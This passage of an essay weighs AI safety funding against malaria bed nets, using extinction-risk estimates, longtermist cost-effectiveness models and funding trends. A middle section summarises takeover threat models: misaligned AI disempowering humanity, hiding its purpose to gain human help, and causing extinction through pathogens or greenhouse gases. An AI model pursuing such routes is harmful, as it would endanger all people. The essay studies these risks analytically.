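
As a check, Carlsmith reduced the argument to three premises and again reached about 5%, but admitted to being used to thinking in terms of the original six. Shorter arguments can also hide how many separate things must happen. Carlsmith had more general doubts too, because detailed visions of the future usually turn out to be wrong and most of the people Carlsmith discussed AI risk with were already concerned about it.

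### Counting the ways to survive

Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne (2026), in *AI Survival Stories*, start from the other end and ask how humanity might escape. They describe four ways:

- *Technical plateau*: scientific barriers stop AI from becoming extremely powerful.
- *Cultural plateau*: humanity bans the research that would make it so.
- *Alignment*: AI becomes extremely powerful, but its goals keep it from destroying humanity.
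- *Oversight*: people reliably detect and disable any system that has destructive goals.

Humanity is destroyed only if all four ways of surviving fail, so the risk is the product of their four chances of failure, each estimated on the assumption that the previous ways have failed. If each has a 50% chance of success, the risk is 0.5^4, or 6.25%. An optimist who gives each a 90% chance of success gets a risk of one in 10,000, while a pessimist who gives each 10% gets about 66%.

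Cappelen and colleagues think optimists are too confident, because each way of surviving faces a serious obstacle. AI is attracting heavy investment and talent, a ban would need cooperation between racing rivals, AI systems may compete with people for resources, and oversight would have to work almost perfectly for a very long time. They conclude that the risk is significant, "say at least 5%". Even someone who is 80% sure that AI will never become extremely powerful must be 75% confident that alignment or oversight would work if it did, to keep the risk down to 5%. But a person could reasonably hold both views, so the calculation only shows what an optimist has to believe.

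This method tends to push the estimate up because it assumes humanity is destroyed unless one of the listed escapes works. Adding a fifth escape with a 50% chance of success would halve the 6.25% estimate to about 3%. Cappelen and colleagues consider other possibilities, such as a lasting stalemate between hostile AI systems or people merging with AI, but treat them as special cases of oversight and alignment.

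Cappelen and colleagues' figures also cover a few thousand years and count near-extinction and the loss of human autonomy as destruction, so they cannot be compared directly with Carlsmith's figure for 2070. Small risks accumulate over such a long time, and a constant risk of 0.1% a year adds up to 63% over a thousand years. In their replies to critics, Cappelen and colleagues rely on this long horizon and also doubt that humanity could deter AI systems vastly more powerful than itself.

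### Whether AI progress can run away

Many of the highest estimates assume that AI will soon improve itself very quickly. According to the singularity hypothesis, once AI can do AI research, each improvement will speed up the next until machines far surpass people. David Thorstad disputes this in *Against the Singularity Hypothesis*. According to a forum *Summary* of the paper, he thinks prolonged growth at such rates is an extraordinary claim that should be considered very unlikely without strong evidence. Good ideas also become harder to find. The Global Priorities Institute's *Summary* gives the example of computer chips, whose capacity doubled about every two years from 1971 to 2014 while the productivity of chip research fell eighteen-fold.

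Whether progress accelerates depends on how quickly ideas become harder to find. Suppose that each doubling of AI capability doubles the amount of research AI can do. If the next doubling is also twice as hard, progress continues at a steady pace, but if it is less than twice as hard, each doubling comes sooner than the last. The fall in chip research productivity was spread over about 21 doublings, so each one made the next only about 15% harder. That is far less than twice as hard, so the chip record alone does not refute the singularity hypothesis. Thorstad's conclusion would be better supported if AI's research output grew much more slowly than its computing power, which might happen if experiments, energy or factories limited research.

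Slower progress would not remove the danger either. Cappelen and colleagues note that even without superintelligence, millions of roughly human-level AI systems could threaten humanity if they controlled much of the economy and many weapons. *Rebooting the Singularity* defends a weaker version of the singularity hypothesis that is easier to support and nearly as worrying for safety. Slower progress would mainly help by giving people more time to notice and correct failures.

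Recent developments have made some people who expected gradual progress less confident that there will be enough time. Axios reports that AI's ability to speed up AI research increased sharply in the year to September 2026. Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (2026) reports that Paul Christiano, a safety researcher who had long expected relatively gradual progress, now sees a "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control in the very near term.

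### From takeover to extinction

Many of these estimates combine extinction with permanent disempowerment, but people could survive an AI takeover. In Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, Ryan Greenblatt guesses that a takeover by misaligned AI would lead to literal extinction about 25% of the time and would kill about half of all living people in expectation.

Greenblatt's main concern is industrial expansion. AI systems with full control might build so much that they make the Earth uninhabitable, even without aiming to kill people. However, keeping humans alive would probably delay the expansion by less than a month and use less than a billionth of the resources the AI systems could eventually reach, so even a very slight preference for human survival could be enough to save people. Greenblatt thinks such a preference is about 85% likely but might fail to protect people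 if, for example, rival AI systems were racing to expand. The resulting risk of extinction from expansion is about 15%. The rest of the 25% comes from killings during the takeover and from AI systems that aim to kill people.

Greenblatt calls these numbers rough, and they depend heavily on the chance that AI would care about people at all. A commenter on the same page puts that chance at no more than 10–15%, which would make extinction the most likely result of a takeover.

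The likelihood of extinction also depends on whether AI would be physically able to kill everyone. Michael Vermeer, a scientist at the research organisation RAND, and two colleagues tested the hypothesis that no describable scenario makes AI a conclusive extinction threat. Vermeer writes in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* that they judged that even detonating all of the world's roughly 12,000 nuclear warheads would probably leave survivors. A pathogen that killed 99.99% of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, easily enough to revive the species. A combination of pathogens might come close to killing everyone, but AI would still have to reach communities that isolated themselves. But AI could make the Earth uninhabitable by secretly producing a few hundred megatons of the most powerful greenhouse gases.

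In each case, the AI would need to aim to cause extinction, control the necessary physical systems, get human help while hiding its purpose, and keep operating after society collapsed. Vermeer's team concluded that extinction would be very hard to cause but could not rule it out. The Existential Risk Observatory's *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction* replies that an AI already in control would not need to act quickly and could complete the extinction at any time.

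Both can be right, because Vermeer considers an attack on a humanity that can still resist, and the Observatory considers what happens after humanity has lost. Vermeer's findings are good evidence that AI is unlikely to cause extinction without first taking over. After a takeover, survival would depend mostly on the AI's goals. Carlsmith's first five premises give a 5.4% chance that humanity permanently loses power by 2070, and multiplying this by Greenblatt's 25% gives a little over a 1% chance of extinction. Which figure matters more to a donor depends on how valuable a world run by AI would be.

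### The ceiling on what money can gain

If the risk of extinction is 5%, all safety work combined can lower it by at most five percentage points. With the restricted estimate of 10^14 future lives, that reduction is worth up to five trillion lives in expectation. At the superforecasters' estimate of 0.38%, the maximum is 380 billion. Both figures are far larger than the 250,000 people saved by the nets, and 0.38% is still almost four times the starting risk that Greaves and MacAskill assumed. The dispute between superforecasters and AI experts therefore does little to undermine the premise that AI could plausibly cause human extinction.

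The ceiling does not show how much of the risk a particular donation would remove. If a billion dollars still removed 1% of the risk, as Greaves and MacAskill assumed, a starting risk of 5% instead of 0.1% would multiply AI safety's lead over the nets by 50, from 4,000 to 200,000. But that share might well change with the starting risk. If someone puts the risk at 50% because the technical problem is hard but soluble, more research could help a great deal. If they choose that figure because they think nothing can stop a reckless race, the billion would achieve almost nothing on their view. A low estimate can also leave little for a donor to do if it assumes that AI companies will fix the problem with their own money.

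## What a billion dollars achieves compared with the best alternative

Greaves and MacAskill suppose that a billion dollars spent on AI safety would remove 1% of a 0.1% risk, an absolute reduction of 10^-5. Each $100 therefore lowers the risk by 10^-12, or one in a trillion. The table shows how many lives that would save in expectation under each of their three population estimates, compared with the 0.025 lives that $100 saves when spent on bed nets at $4,000 per life.

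| Expected future lives | Lives saved per $100 on AI safety | Multiple of nets |
|---|---|---|
| 10^24 (main) | 1 trillion | 40 trillion |
| 10^18 (low) | 1 million | 40 million |
| 10^14 (restricted) | 100 | 4,000 |

Even on the restricted estimate, AI safety spending saves one life per dollar in expectation, and no plausible correction to the price of nets would make them as cost-effective. The comparison depends far more on the two judgements about AI, the 0.1% and especially the 1%, which is not based on any data.

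### What the nets achieve

The cost of the alternative has changed since 2021. According to GiveWell's *Our Top Charities* (2025), nets cost an average of $5,500 per life saved in grants from 2022 to 2024, while the other three top programmes cost between $3,500 and $4,500. At $5,500 per life, the donor's billion saves about 180,000 people instead of 250,000, and AI safety's advantage on the restricted estimate grows from 4,000 times to 5,500 times.

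GiveWell's *Against Malaria Foundation — ITN Campaigns in DRC in 2027-2029* (2026) describes the evaluator's largest grant so far, $276 million for mosquito nets in the Democratic Republic of the Congo. GiveWell expects the grant to avert about 67,000 deaths, or one for every $4,100. The estimate treats only about 46 million of the 92 million nets the grant pays for as additional, because the Global Fund, an international health funder, would otherwise have bought and delivered some itself.

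GiveWell's researchers also checked that nets work in the DRC. They compared nearby households on opposite sides of provincial borders, where one province had recently handed out nets and the other had not. *The Research behind Our $276 Million Grant for Malaria Nets in DRC* reports that the net campaigns reduced both malaria infections and child deaths. GiveWell (2026) still calls its cost-effectiveness numbers "extremely rough". For the DRC grant, the middle half of its range runs from 5.4 to 20.8 times its benchmark, the good done by giving cash to people in poverty. The top of that range is about four times the bottom, whereas a realistic range for AI safety would span several factors of ten.

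A billion dollars would probably save fewer lives per dollar than the best grants do. GiveWell expects to grant more than $1 billion in 2026 and aims to add at least $2.5 billion for malaria from 2027 to 2032, so global health programmes can use money on this scale. But GiveWell now funds programmes that do only six times as much good as its benchmark, whereas it rates the Congo grant at sixteen times. If saving lives makes up the same share of the benefit in both, a programme rated at six times saves a life for about $11,000, and a billion dollars would save about 90,000 people.

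Greaves and MacAskill allow that a more speculative near-term project might do more good than bed nets, and it would be fairer to compare AI risk reduction, which is also speculative, with a project of that kind. On their numbers, though, the near-term project would have to do thousands of times as much good as nets to match it.

### The break-even population

AI safety matches the nets when the expected number of future lives, multiplied by the absolute risk reduction, equals the number of people the nets save. Rearranged, that gives:

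break-even population = lives saved by nets ÷ absolute risk reduction

If a billion dollars can either save 180,000 lives or reduce extinction risk by 10^-5, the two uses break even when 18 billion future lives are at stake. At the older cost of $4,000 per life, the break-even number is 25 billion. Both numbers are below the lowest population estimate, the 26 billion births that remain if fertility never recovers.

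The next table shows how the break-even population changes with the starting risk and with the share of catastrophes that the billion averts.

| Starting risk | Billion averts 1% | Billion averts 0.01% | Billion averts 0.001% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 360 million | 36 billion | 360 billion |
| 0.1% | 18 billion | 1.8 trillion | 18 trillion |
| 0.001% | 1.8 trillion | 180 trillion | 1,800 trillion |

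Only two of the nine figures exceed the restricted estimate of 100 trillion, and both require a starting risk of 0.001%. In the bottom right-hand case, $100 spent on AI safety saves only 0.001 lives. Greaves and MacAskill call the combination of beliefs behind this case unreasonable, though they grant that the point is contentious. The starting risk is easier to reject, since even the superforecasters' 0.38% is hundreds of times higher. A very small share is harder to rule out because nobody has measured it.

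Dominance also requires much more than breaking even. For AI safety to do a thousand times as much good as nets in the middle row, the future must hold 18 trillion lives if the billion dollars averts 1% of catastrophes, and 18,000 trillion if it averts 0.001%.

### How much of the risk money can remove

One way to check the 1% is to compare it with Greaves and MacAskill's figures for other dangers. For pandemics, they use Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie's estimate that spending $250 billion on health systems would lower the chance of an extinction-level pandemic this century by at least 1% of its starting value, which Greaves and MacAskill take to be about one in 22,000. On these figures, a billion dollars lowers the risk by about 1.8 × 10^-9, so they are assuming that AI safety spending reduces extinction risk more than 5,000 times as much per dollar.

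The greater danger of AI accounts for a factor of 22 in that gap. The remaining factor of 250 comes from assuming that averting 1% of AI catastrophes costs one billion dollars, instead of the 250 billion used for pandemics. Some difference is reasonable, because the pandemic figure uses the highest cost estimates for a broad programme not designed to prevent extinction. But if AI catastrophes were equally expensive to prevent, AI safety's lead over nets would fall from a factor of 5,500 to 22.

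The comparison matters most for readers who accept only the restricted population estimate. On that estimate, $100 spent on reducing pandemic risk saves about 0.02 lives, roughly as many as $100 spent on bed nets, and $100 spent on finding the remaining large asteroids saves 0.00003. Of the examples Greaves and MacAskill work through, only AI safety still saves far more lives per dollar than bed nets, and it has the weakest evidence.

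A simple model offers a rough check on whether 1% is a reasonable order of magnitude. Greaves and Tarsney cite an argument by Owen Cotton-Barratt that spending on a problem of unknown difficulty brings roughly logarithmic returns within a central range. Suppose that making AI safe has a fixed but unknown price between $1 billion and $1 trillion, and that the price is equally likely to fall in any tenfold range, such as $1 billion to $10 billion or $10 billion to $100 billion. If others will spend $10 billion before dangerous systems arrive, catastrophe follows whenever the price is higher than that. An extra billion averts it when the price is between $10 billion and $11 billion, which is about 2% of the catastrophic cases. If others will spend $100 billion, the share falls to about 0.4%.

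So 1% is not an absurd guess. But the range of prices is invented, and the model assumes that enough money would always solve the problem. Research funding would not help if the method existed but a reckless developer ignored it.

The share may also depend on the starting risk. Suppose the billion lowers the odds of catastrophe, meaning the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it does not, by 1%. A starting risk of 0.1% then falls by 0.001 percentage points, as Greaves and MacAskill assume. A risk of 50% falls by 0.25 points, but a risk of 99% falls by only 0.01 points. The reduction is small near zero because there is little risk to remove, and small near certainty because a project that blocks one route to catastrophe usually leaves others open. Someone who thinks catastrophe is 99% likely cannot assume that a billion dollars would avert 1% of cases, because on this model it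 averts about one in 10,000.

Greaves and MacAskill also answer people who doubt that money can help. A donor could pay for research into which projects would work, or invest the money until a good opportunity appears. To reject strong longtermism as hopeless, a critic must therefore be almost certain that nothing useful can be done now and that nobody will find anything useful to do later. This argument defends strong longtermism well, but it is a weak reason to fund today's AI safety projects, since it would apply even if all of them were useless.

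### When safety work raises the risk

Some safety work makes AI more capable or speeds up its development. In 2017 Paul Christiano and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind published a way to train AI systems on people's judgements of their behaviour, partly as a step towards safer AI. OpenAI later used the technique to train ChatGPT, whose success drew money and competitors into the field. The technique also made models better at following instructions, so its overall effect on extinction risk is hard to judge.

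Greaves and Tarsney note that if the danger from human-level AI depends on the values of the governments and companies that first build it, and those values tend to improve over time, then an earlier arrival means more risk. They raise this as a doubt about faster economic growth, but it applies equally to research that makes such AI arrive sooner.

Funders take the possibility of harm seriously. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, which mostly supports work on AI risk, recommended 115 grants in its main round of 2026. According to Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), the fund's organisers also asked outside groups for opinions on 30 to 35 proposals, under a scheme for grants whose balance of good and harm was disputed. Informed people therefore disagree about whether such grants help or harm, as well as how much, though this does not show that any of the proposals would have done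 harm.

Greaves and MacAskill reply that it would be "overly pessimistic" to think success no more likely than a counterproductive result. If success is more likely, and the possible gains and losses are equally large, the expected effect is positive, but it may be much smaller. Suppose a project has a 55% chance of lowering the risk by one part in 100,000 and a 45% chance of raising it by the same amount. On average it lowers the risk by one part in a million, a tenth of the original figure, so its advantage over the nets falls from a factor of 5,500 to 550. If the percentages are reversed, the project does harm on average, and a larger future makes that harm worse.

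### A less neglected field

Greaves and MacAskill call neglect "crucial" to their argument. When they wrote, Open Philanthropy was the only major foundation with AI risk as a key focus, and it spent under $30 million a year on it. Open Philanthropy is now called Coefficient Giving. Its *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* reports AI safety commitments of $168 million in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, with more than $1 billion expected for 2026.

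Other donors' giving has grown too. Manifund's figures for 13 funders add up to about $566 million in 2025 and an expected $1.85 billion in 2026, though some money appears twice because funders give to one another. These sums mainly cover philanthropy. AI companies also pay their own safety researchers, and governments run safety institutes. Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft are among the backers of the UK AI Security Institute's alignment research fund, which totals over £27 million.

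The logarithmic curve in Greaves and Tarsney's model gives a rough idea of how much this growth matters. An extra billion would have raised yearly spending 34-fold in 2020, from $30 million to $1.03 billion. In 2026 it raises spending by about half, from $1.85 billion to $2.85 billion. On this curve, the earlier billion does about eight times as much good. If 1% was the right guess in 2020 for the share of catastrophes a billion would avert, the right guess now is about 0.12%, and the lead over nets on the restricted estimate falls from about 5,500-fold to 670-fold.

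That calculation probably overstates the decline, because $30 million was one foundation's budget, not the whole field's. New opportunities also appear as AI changes. Coefficient Giving has approved $160 million for Resolution, a new alignment research organisation led by Geoffrey Irving, and encourages other groups to ask for more money for computing power and salaries. But it says that staff time is the main limit on its own growth, and that there are more promising projects than people to work on them. When people are scarcer than money, a skilled researcher who joins the field may add more than a donor.

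Much more money for AI safety may be coming. The Next Web reports an estimate by Nan Ransohoff, of the payments company Stripe, that the OpenAI Foundation and Anthropic's founders and employees together hold about $370 billion in philanthropic assets. The model *AI safety philanthropic capital* estimates that this would provide about $6.84 billion a year for AI safety, strictly defined. The amount is very uncertain because most of it depends on two sources, the OpenAI Foundation's stake in OpenAI and the wealth of Anthropic's founders. At that level of spending, the donor's billion would do about a third as much good as it does now, on the same logarithmic curve. This favours giving early, unless the later donors would have paid for the same projects anyway.

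Returns are also falling in global health. Coefficient Giving's *Increasing Our 2026 Allocation to GiveWell's Recommendations to $1 Billion* (2026) announces that the foundation has halved the amount of good it requires per dollar from health and development grants, partly because it expects more money. The largest philanthropic funder of AI safety is giving about a billion dollars each to AI safety and global health in the same year. This fits a belief that AI safety has marginal priority with diminishing returns, but it would fit dominance only if Coefficient Giving had run out of AI projects worth funding.

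### From the next dollar to every dollar

The minimal longtermism that Greaves and Tarsney draw from the standard argument concerns only the next unit of resources. It could be true even if spending on risks from technology lost its advantage once it reached, say, 2% of world income.

Greaves and Tarsney contrast this view with *expansive longtermism*, which adds that very many kinds of action can greatly improve the far future, and that effects on the far future determine the value of our options in nearly every decision, including what to have for breakfast. It also holds that all this would probably remain true for decades even if the world spent more than half its income on the far future. Greaves and Tarsney think expansive longtermism may be true but find the arguments for it much more speculative.

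Dominance needs something like the expansive claim about resources. If donors can set every other cause aside, every dollar that now goes to those causes must do more good in AI safety. Charitable giving in the United States, which *AI safety philanthropic capital* puts at about $617 billion a year, is over 330 times what philanthropists expect to spend on AI safety in 2026. If returns are logarithmic and all of that giving went to AI safety, the last dollar would do about 1/330 as much good as the next dollar does today. If AI safety now does 5,500 times as much good per dollar as nets, that lead would shrink to about 17 times, and a lead of 670 times would shrink to two. A lead of four times, which earlier sections reached with more cautious inputs, would disappear once spending passed about $7 billion. Nets would also do more good per dollar than they do now, because their best opportunities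 would be unfunded.

American charity is only about 0.6% of world income, so dominance over charitable giving alone does not require the full expansive view. Dominance over every altruistic use of resources requires more, because governments also spend money to help people and many people devote their careers to helping others. Someone with $1,000 to give cannot noticeably change how crowded the field is, so marginal priority is enough to make AI safety the best use of the whole gift.

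The expansive claim about kinds of action would count against the dominance of AI safety. If a donor could also do enormous good by investing money for later generations or by helping people to settle space, which Greaves and Tarsney consider the two most promising alternatives, AI safety would have serious rivals. They also describe a future in which direct safety work soon uses up its best opportunities, and the best remaining ways to reduce risk are competent government, good education and a healthy economy. They find this somewhat more plausible than a future in which most people work on preventing catastrophes and live on rice and beans. A donor in the first future would still have reason to put the long term first, but might do so by funding schools.

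Greaves and MacAskill claim only that the world is clearly spending far less than it should on the best long-term projects. In a footnote, they ask whether strong longtermism would still be true if 10% of world output already went to those projects, and answer, "We aren't sure." That would be about $10 trillion a year, more than 5,000 times what philanthropists expect to give to AI safety in 2026.

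## Whether surviving this century secures a long future

The restricted estimate of 10^14 future lives, which gives AI safety its 5,500-fold lead over the nets, is based on ten billion people living in each of the next 10,000 centuries. Preventing an AI catastrophe secures those lives only if nothing else kills everyone in the meantime. In *High risk, low reward*, Thorstad accepts the total view and expected value for the sake of argument, but still concludes that the more dangerous people think the world is, the less they should expect to gain from making this century safer.

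### The Simple Model

Thorstad starts from a model by the philosopher Toby Ord. Every century that humanity survives has the same value *v*, every century carries the same risk *r* of extinction, and nothing of value follows extinction. The chance of surviving two centuries is (1 − *r*)², the chance of surviving three is (1 − *r*)³, and so on, so the expected value of the future is a geometric series:

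*v*(1 − *r*) + *v*(1 − *r*)² + *v*(1 − *r*)³ + … = *v*(1 − *r*)/*r*

If the risk of extinction is 20% per century, the future is worth only 4*v*, where *v* is the value of one century of human life. If the risk is 0.1% per century, the future is worth 999*v*.

Suppose a donor lowers this century's risk by an absolute amount *d* and leaves later risks unchanged. If humanity survives this century, it gains *v* and can expect another *v*(1 − *r*)/*r*, for a total of *v*/*r*. The donation makes survival more likely by *d*, so it is worth *dv*/*r*. A relative cut by a fraction *f* is an absolute cut of *fr*, so it is worth *fv*, whatever the value of *r*. Halving this century's risk from 20% to 10% therefore does as much good as halving it from 2% to 1%, and removing the risk entirely is worth *v*, the value of one extra century.

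Even if extinction risk stays constant at 20% per century, reducing it could save many lives. With ten billion lives per century and the 10^-5 reduction that Greaves and MacAskill assume for a billion dollars, the expected gain is 10^-5 × 10^10 / 0.2 = 500,000 lives, at $2,000 each. That is nearly three times the 180,000 people the nets save, but the lead is small enough that one correction could reverse it. If the growth of the field has cut the effect of an extra billion to about an eighth, as the logarithmic curve suggests, the figure drops to about 60,000 lives, a third of what the nets save.

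### Growth in value

Later centuries might be worth more than this one because more people are alive or their lives are better. Thorstad considers futures in which the value of the *n*th century is *n*, *n*² or *n*³ times *v*. The table shows the value of a 10% relative cut in this century's risk in each case.

| Value of the *n*th century | Risk 20% | Risk 2% | Risk 0.2% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 0.1*v* | 0.1*v* | 0.1*v* |
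| Linear growth | 0.5*v* | 5*v* | 50*v* |
| Quadratic growth | 4.5*v* | 495*v* | 49,950*v* |
| Cubic growth | 60.5*v* | 73,505*v* | 75 million *v* |

Growth raises every figure, but it raises the figures that assume a low risk far more, because most of the value then lies in distant centuries that a pessimist does not expect humanity to reach. With quadratic growth, someone who puts the risk at 20% should value the cut about 10,000 times less than someone who puts it at 0.2%.

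For the donor, though, growth matters even when the risk is 20% per century. The billion is worth about 2.5 million lives with linear growth, 22 million with quadratic growth and 300 million with cubic growth, and the last figure is almost 1,700 times what the nets achieve. Growth would be roughly cubic if people spread through space in every direction at a steady speed. The 300 million figure assumes that this expansion begins at once, with eight times as many lives in the next century as in this one and a thousand times as many in the tenth. Demographers expect the human population to shrink. If expansion begins a thousand years from now, a 20% risk per century leaves about one chance in nine that anyone will be there to begin it.

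If each century were worth at least 25% more than the last, this exponential growth would offset a 20% risk of extinction per century, and the expected value of the future would be infinite. Thorstad thinks such growth cannot continue indefinitely. If income per person grew by 2.1% a year, it would pass 10^100 dollars within 110 centuries.

A donor might also lower the risk in later centuries, for instance by founding lasting institutions. Thorstad shows that on the Simple Model, if the starting risk is 20% per century, a 10% relative cut in every future century is worth only five-ninths of a century. Even a 90% cut in every century is worth only 45 centuries, so the future stays short unless the risk becomes very small.

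### Cumulative and background risk

Bostrom's claim that reducing existential risk by one millionth of one percentage point is worth 100 million lives multiplies 10^-8 by 10^16 future lives. Thorstad objects that this confuses two kinds of risk. *Period risk* is the chance of catastrophe in a single century, and *cumulative risk* is the chance that one happens at some point over the whole span. Over *N* centuries, a constant period risk *r* produces a cumulative risk of 1 − (1 − *r*)^*N*. For humanity to have even one chance in 100 million of lasting a billion years, or ten million centuries, the period risk must stay below about two in a million. A tiny cut in cumulative risk can therefore require an enormous cut in period risk, mostly in centuries that nobody alive can influence.

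Thorstad describes this as a coordination problem between generations. If the present generation runs a one in ten risk of extinction, 100,000 later generations would have to run no risk at all to bring the average down to one in a million per century. Each of them would suffer only a small part of the harm of extinction and could not punish its successors for carelessness.

The mistake is in the number of lives, and the formula for the good done still holds as long as the value of survival allows for later disasters. For a population of ten billion that would otherwise last a million years, Thorstad calculates about 4 × 10^10 expected lives at a constant risk of 20% per century, 10^12 at 1% and 10^13 at 0.1%. Spending the donor's billion on AI risk would do about 55 times as much good as spending it on bed nets if the risk is 1%, and about 550 times as much if it is 0.1%.

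*Background risk* is the danger that remains after a donor has dealt with one threat. Thorstad's example is Millett and Snyder-Beattie's $250 billion programme against pandemics, which would cut biological risk by 1% in relative terms. They multiplied that reduction by 10^16 future years of life, which treats a world that escapes the pandemic as safe for the next million years. Thorstad separates the biological risk, which the programme lowers, from all the other risk, which it leaves unchanged. The table gives the cost per year of life saved, using one of Millett and Snyder-Beattie's three estimates of biological risk.

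| Total risk per century | Biological risk cut in every century | Biological risk cut in this century only |
|---|---|---|
| Ignored, as in the original | $18–50 | – |
| 1% | $18–50 | $1,800–5,000 |
| 20% | $7,100–20,000 | $35,000–100,000 |

Thorstad estimates that the best global health programmes cost around $100 per year of life. The pandemic-prevention programme is more cost-effective than that in the original calculation. It is far less cost-effective when the total risk is 20% and the benefit lasts one century, because averting a pandemic then gains five centuries on average instead of 10,000.

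The same difficulty applies to AI safety. Ord estimated the total risk of existential catastrophe over the next century at one in six, and the risk from AI at one in ten. If AI safety work removed only the risk from AI, a risk of about one in fifteen would remain. If that risk then recurred every century, surviving this century would give humanity an expected 15 more centuries, and the donor's billion would save about 1.5 million lives in expectation, eight times as many as the nets would.

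### The time of perils

Someone who thinks the present is very dangerous can still hold that surviving this century secures a long future if they accept the *time of perils* hypothesis, that extinction risk is high now but will soon fall to a very low level and stay there. The astronomer Carl Sagan supposed that many civilisations gain the power to destroy themselves before they learn to control it, and that those that survive this stage are safe.

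Thorstad's version has *N* dangerous centuries with risk *r*, starting with this one, followed by a much lower risk for ever. If *V* is the expected value of a future that begins with the lower risk, a relative cut *f* in this century's risk is worth:

*fv*[1 − (1 − *r*)^*N*] + *fr*(1 − *r*)^(*N* − 1) × *V*

The first term is the gain during the dangerous period and cannot exceed one century. The second is the increase in the chance of reaching the safe period that results from the cut, multiplied by that period's value. The next table gives Thorstad's results for a 10% relative cut when the present risk is 20%. The last column applies the same formula to the donor's billion.

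| Dangerous centuries | Later risk 1% | Later risk 0.1% | Later risk 0.01% | Lives saved by the billion (later risk 0.01%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.6*v* | 16*v* | 160*v* | 800 million |
| 5 | 0.9*v* | 8.3*v* | 82*v* | 410 million |
| 10 | 0.4*v* | 2.8*v* | 26.9*v* | 135 million |
| 20 | 0.1*v* | 0.4*v* | 3.0*v* | 15 million |
| 50 | 0.1*v* | 0.1*v* | 0.1*v* | 520,000 |

With two dangerous centuries and a later risk of 0.01%, saving a life costs a little over $1, and AI safety does about 4,400 times as much good as the nets. With fifty dangerous centuries, the gain is almost the same as if the danger never ended. Thorstad compares two people who each have a 20% chance of dying every day. One faces this risk for a weekend and should spend heavily on staying alive. The other faces it for a year, will almost certainly die anyway, and might do better to enjoy the time left.

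Later risk could be as low as 0.01% per century only if the dangers that people create disappeared almost completely, because Ord estimates that same level of risk from natural dangers such as asteroids and supervolcanoes alone.

The formula also shows that a high risk today does not in itself make safety work less valuable. If the danger ends with this century, an absolute cut *d* is worth *d*(*v* + *V*) whatever the present risk, and a relative cut is worth more when the present risk is higher. Thorstad suggests that people who warn of high risk may have been unknowingly supporting their opponents' case, but this is true only to the extent that a high risk now is a reason to expect a high risk later.

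The danger might also return. Muñoz Morán's *The Value of Existential Risk Mitigation* adds a second dangerous period some centuries after the first, and finds that it lowers the value of reducing risk now by only about 25%. This is roughly as expected, since a single later period with a 20% chance of extinction removes about a fifth of the value beyond it. Repeated dangerous periods lower the value much more. If one with a 20% chance of extinction comes every thousand years, humanity lasts about 5,000 years on average, and the donor's billion saves about 5 million lives, or under thirty times as many as the nets.

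In Muñoz Morán's other results, the value of an intervention of fixed strength and duration differs by about eight orders of magnitude between the least and most favourable combinations of risk and growth.

Someone unsure which story is true can average the two estimates, weighting each by their credence in it: 500,000 lives if the risk stays at 20% permanently, and 800 million if it falls to 0.01% after two dangerous centuries. A credence of roughly 0.2% in the second story is enough to put AI safety ten times ahead of the nets, and a credence of a little under a quarter puts it a thousand times ahead. The case for marginal priority therefore requires only a slight chance that the danger will pass, but the case for dominance, on this population estimate, requires a substantial one.

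### Wisdom, wealth and space

Sagan and Ord hope that humanity will become wise enough to handle its own power. Ord compares humanity to an adolescent who may acquire virtues such as patience, prudence and unity. Thorstad finds too little detail in this to support a fall in risk of several orders of magnitude. Unity would help because a world government would count the harm extinction would do to everyone, most of which is ignored by a country that looks after only its own citizens. But a country with 5% of the world's people already counts a twentieth of that harm, so a world government would have only twenty times as much reason to care about safety. It would have less than seven times as much reason as China or India, which each have more than 15% of the world's people. Patience would also be hard to increase enough, since voters would probably reject a government much more patient than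 they are.

Thorstad has shown that good intentions are unlikely to be enough, but not that risk will stay high. A twentyfold increase in concern could lead to treaties or inspections that reduce the risk by a factor of much more than twenty, or it could lead to neither.

*Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2024) begins with a model in which the risk at any moment depends only on the level of technology. The probability of surviving for ever is e^(−*R*), where *R* is the total of all future risk, so humanity can survive for ever only if risk falls towards zero fast enough to keep *R* finite. Stopping technological progress would hold risk at today's level for ever, which would make *R* infinite. If *R* is finite, faster progress along the same technological path lowers it, because people spend less time at each dangerous stage.

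To explain why risk would fall, they add a planner who can give up consumption for safety. The risk is proportional to *A*^α × *x*^β, where *A* is the level of technology and *x* is the share of possible consumption that society allows itself. Better technology raises the risk if nothing else changes. But as people grow richer, extra consumption matters less to them and their lives are worth more, so the planner gives up more consumption for safety. If the benefit of extra consumption falls quickly enough, risk first rises and then falls, a pattern economists call a *Kuznets curve*.

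Consumption and safety can increase together. If α is 1, β is 2, and technology improves 16-fold while society cuts *x* to an eighth of its former level, consumption still doubles, and the risk falls to 16 × 1/64, or a quarter, of what it was. But people forgo seven-eighths of the consumption they could otherwise have had.

Thorstad calls an earlier version of this model, by Aschenbrenner alone, one of the best arguments for the time of perils, but raises several doubts about it. In that version, risk came from consumption, whereas the risks from AI and engineered pathogens come from technology. Safety research can also create risks. A system that deflects asteroids away from Earth could also steer one towards it, and Ord thinks researching such systems would be a mistake. The model also assumes that society allocates its resources optimally, but safety benefits every country, so each has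 an incentive to let others pay for it.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner believe their newer model withstands this criticism. It does tie risk directly to technology, and its planner can be impatient, so the result does not depend on people caring much about the distant future. But it still assumes one planner acting for the whole world, which is not how companies and governments racing to build AI behave. Trammell and Aschenbrenner also accept that sufficiently extreme policy failures would reverse their conclusion. The timing matters too, because risk in Aschenbrenner's earlier version could keep rising for several centuries.

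The latest version of *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2025) concludes that total risk is typically lowest at a positive rate of technological growth, which may easily be high. This is an argument against general stagnation. It gives less guidance about AI, because the 2024 version allows that slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up protective ones may be safer than changing the pace of everything.

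Space settlement is a weaker argument for expecting a short period of danger. An asteroid cannot destroy both Earth and Mars, but natural dangers make up only about one part in 1,700 of the total risk Ord estimates. Thorstad points out that a few Martian colonists would probably not stop a hostile superintelligence that had taken over Earth. People could also carry a pathogen to other planets. Colonies several light-years apart would have years of warning before some kinds of disaster reached them, but humanity would first have to survive the many centuries it would take to settle them.

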